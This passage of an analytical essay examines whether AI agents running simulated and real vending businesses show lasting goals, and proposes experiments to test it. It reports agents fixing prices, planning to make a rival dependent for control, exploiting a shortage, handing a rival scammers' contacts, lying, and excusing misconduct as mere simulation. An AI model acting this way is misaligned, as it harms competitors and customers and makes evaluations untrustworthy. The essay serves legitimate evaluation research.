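The agent used 836 messages, or 42% of its allowance, between giving up and noticing that date. Its instructions and prospects were the same at both points, but it had begun paying attention to a different line of an old email. This episode fits a reaction to context better than any other in the first Vending-Bench.

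These failures come from models of early 2025, and idleness has become much less common since. thezvi quotes Andon Labs as saying that the best models no longer struggle with long-term coherence. Claude Opus 4.8 still turned passive partway through its best run of CEO-Bench, but idleness is no longer good evidence that the leading models only react. Claudius's habit of giving way to customers may have lasted longer, since it persisted across three versions of Claude.

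### Motivated to win or trained to please

Andon Labs and Anthropic explain their agents' behavior differently. According to Inc., Andon Labs called Opus 4.6 "highly motivated to win" and said it took concerning actions more often than earlier models in trying to win. In a passage quoted by thezvi, the company says that Claude is now "far more than a 'helpful assistant'". It connects the change to developers' increasing use of goal-directed reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching an objective, alongside the older training that rewards helpful answers.

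Andon Labs also describes some Claude models as power-seeking. It cites Fable 5's plan to turn a rival into a wholesale customer. Fable 5 wrote of "an opportunity to profit while locking him into a dependent relationship" in which it would control the supply chain. Earlier models had also used supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

The plan was to gain influence over a rival's prices, and its stated purpose was profit. In a one-year game, an agent that wants the highest balance has a use for that kind of power only until the last day. So "power-seeking" describes a method here, and an assigned goal is enough to explain it. An assigned goal is also enough to explain the motivation to win, since the prompt defines winning and sets when the contest ends.

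Some of the winning moves did not require planning beyond the current day. When a rival machine ran short of Kit Kats in the Arena, Opus 4.6 raised its own price for them by 75%, according to a news report carried by Radio Royal.

The instructions can't fully explain the misconduct, though. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than other recent Claude models and showed none of their other deceptive or power-seeking behavior. Some of that behavior returned in Fable 5, which was released less than two weeks later. All these models played the same kind of game for the same kind of score, so the differences between them presumably come from training. But the differences only show what a model will do to reach an objective, not whether it cares about anything after the objective expires.

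Anthropic also explained Claude's problems in Project Vend as a result of training, but of the opposite kind, in which Claude had learned to be too agreeable. After the second phase, Anthropic still suspected that this caused many of the problems, and wrote that the models were not making decisions by "hard-nosed market principles".

If that is right, Claude's helpfulness comes closer to passing the test of changed instructions than any concern for the future does. Anthropic told Claudius to make profits, then rewrote its instructions, replaced the model twice and put a manager over it. Claudius's eagerness to please lasted through all these changes, but it worked against investment because it led the agent to give things away.

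The two explanations are compatible, since they mostly concern different models. Claudius ran on Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, while Andon Labs noticed the change with Opus 4.6. The same shift appears in the simulation. In earlier Arena rounds, agents tended to help when asked, whereas Opus 4.6 answered a request for good suppliers with the contact details of scammers. Neither explanation involves a model caring about later periods without an assignment.

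Anthropic also looked directly for lasting goals when it tested Opus 4.6 before release. The system card, the safety report published with the model, describes no sign of "unexpected coherent goals" during training. Further investigations found no evidence of hidden goals. In a comparison based on about 2,400 automated investigations, the model scored about the same as its predecessor on inappropriate attempts at self-preservation.

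Most of these tests were poorly suited to finding a goal that shows up only over months. Anthropic warns that its average scores can't reliably distinguish erratic behavior from a coherent trend, because each investigation consists of at most a few dozen separate conversations. It also observed versions of the model that were still changing during training. The results make a strong hidden goal in Opus 4.6 less likely, but they don't rule out a mild preference for keeping a business going.

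### Playing a game

Critics of Andon Labs' reading doubt that a model's behavior in a game shows much about its aims. If a company tells a model to do what it takes, and the model can tell that nobody will get hurt, ruthless play may show only that it understood the task. The report carried by Radio Royal says that Claude had followed its instructions. TechRepublic cautions that Claude Opus 5's result does not prove how the model would behave in a live business.

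Critics can point to the agents' own statements. Opus 4.6 wrote about "in-game time" and "the simulation", Claude World reports. Opus 4.8 reasoned that "Price coordination via messaging is allowed in this sim", according to Andon Labs. The company acknowledges that a model can excuse its behavior this way if it doesn't think real people are affected. One of its researchers told the press it seemed likely that Opus 4.6 had figured out it was in a simulation.

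But awareness of the simulation did not always make the agents behave worse. When Opus 4.8 turned down collusion, the consequences it feared included punishments that the designers might have programmed. Fable 5 called price-fixing wrong "even in a simulation" before it changed its mind. It also refused when Andon Labs tried to get it to commit insurance fraud. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily somebody could detect an act, but warns against reading too much into a single evaluation.

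Some of the reactions collected by thezvi are more relaxed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tentatively thought that Opus 4.6's behavior was mostly reasonable and probably resulted from inoculation prompting. In this training method, developers tell a model that an exploit is acceptable in a particular exercise, so that using it there doesn't teach the model to cheat elsewhere. He added that the model should make clear to its operator when its strategy involves lying. Sam Bowman of Anthropic warned that a model asked to be ruthless might be ruthless, and noted that Opus 4.6 could tell it was in a game.

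According to TechFeed's summary of press coverage of Opus 5, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs has replied to this objection by saying that nobody has established that models can tell a benchmark from reality. If they can't do so reliably, a model that behaves badly whenever it believes it is in a game will sometimes behave badly in a real business.

The evidence on that reply is mixed. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 can often distinguish tests from real use, even when it doesn't say so. But in a later assessment of security incidents, Anthropic described a model that repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. A model's remark about being in a simulation is therefore not a reliable sign that it is in one, or even that it believes so.

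Petersson's reply seems good enough to justify continued concern about misconduct, but it is less helpful on whether agents have lasting goals. An agent that regards its shop as part of a game has no reason to care about the shop once the game is over, even if it would care about a real one. The simulations could therefore miss a lasting goal, and an agent's willingness to lie in them doesn't show that it has one. The real shops avoid this problem, but nobody has changed their end dates or instructions in a way that would test for lasting goals.

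### The missing comparisons

The most direct test would be to run the same business with different end dates. Researchers could save a Vending-Bench 2 run at day 300 and start 20 copies, telling ten that the year ends on day 365 as planned and the other ten that it now ends on day 320. On the Red Bull figures used earlier, a 60-can order stops paying off with fewer than 13 days left, so an agent planning for its assigned date should shrink its orders from about day 307 in the shorter version. An agent that expected the shop to stay open after the test would keep ordering normally in both versions.

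Each copy would cover at most 65 of the year's 365 days, so all 20 together would cost less than four full runs if costs are spread evenly over the year. They would also give clearer results than the usual five runs per setting. Suppose 80% of the agents in one group and 20% in the other kept placing large orders after day 307. A gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in five with five agents per group, and about one time in 40 with ten.

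A hidden end date would add something else. Suppose the agent knows only that the business has a fixed chance h of closing each day. The weight on money that arrives after t days is then

λ(t) = (1 − h)^t

With a 1% daily chance of closure, money due in ten days has a weight of about 0.90. The stock in the earlier example, which costs $60 and has a 90% chance of bringing in $100 after ten days, is worth about $81 on average, so the agent should buy it. It should keep buying every day the shop is open, as long as the daily chance of closure is below about 4%. With a known end date, it should refuse the same purchase in the last ten days. An agent that buys equally often in both versions is not planning around the date, though the comparison alone can't show whether the cause is a lasting goal or inattention.

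Some published work comes close to this. Backlund and Petersson varied the starting balance, the daily fee and the size of the context window, but kept the limit of 2,000 messages. In 2026 Chen and colleagues tested agents on both 50-day and 500-day versions of CEO-Bench, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed the deadline in single investment questions. Neither of these two studies changed the end date for an agent already running a business. Such an agent would have stock on order and existing customers, which would make its investment choices informative.

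Researchers could also let an agent pay to leave something for a later run. Vending-Bench 2 starts every run from the same $500, so nothing an agent builds up carries over. Suppose that on day 360 the agent could pay $100 to leave the next operator a full machine worth $300. Under the scoring rule it should refuse, because any payment lowers its final balance. If it paid, the researchers could raise the price to see how much it valued the machine's future.

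A model trained to be helpful might pay because it takes the offer as a request, so another group should get the same offer on behalf of an unrelated business. If those agents pay as readily, generosity explains it. Refusals would also be hard to interpret. An agent might care about the shop but still refuse because of the instruction in its prompt that only its bank balance counts, so the researchers would have to run the test again without that instruction.

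The remaining comparison is a period with no assigned goal. The AI Village has come closest to this, with free weeks in August and October 2025 and another free period in February 2026. But the organisers asked the agents to choose their own goals, which is still an instruction, and the agents had a shared chat and memory files full of earlier tasks.

A cleaner version would start when a simulated year ends. The agent would keep its money, tools and notes, and the software would send a message that the scoring was over, then only the date each morning. It could not send the old reminder to continue the mission, because that would assign a goal again. If the agent kept restocking the machine for several weeks, that would be some evidence of a concern that outlasts the task. Habit could produce the same behavior for a while, so stronger evidence would be something the agent had not been doing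 all year, such as saving for a second machine. An agent without a goal might also ask somebody for a new task, as Gemini 2.0 Flash did when it thought its business had failed.
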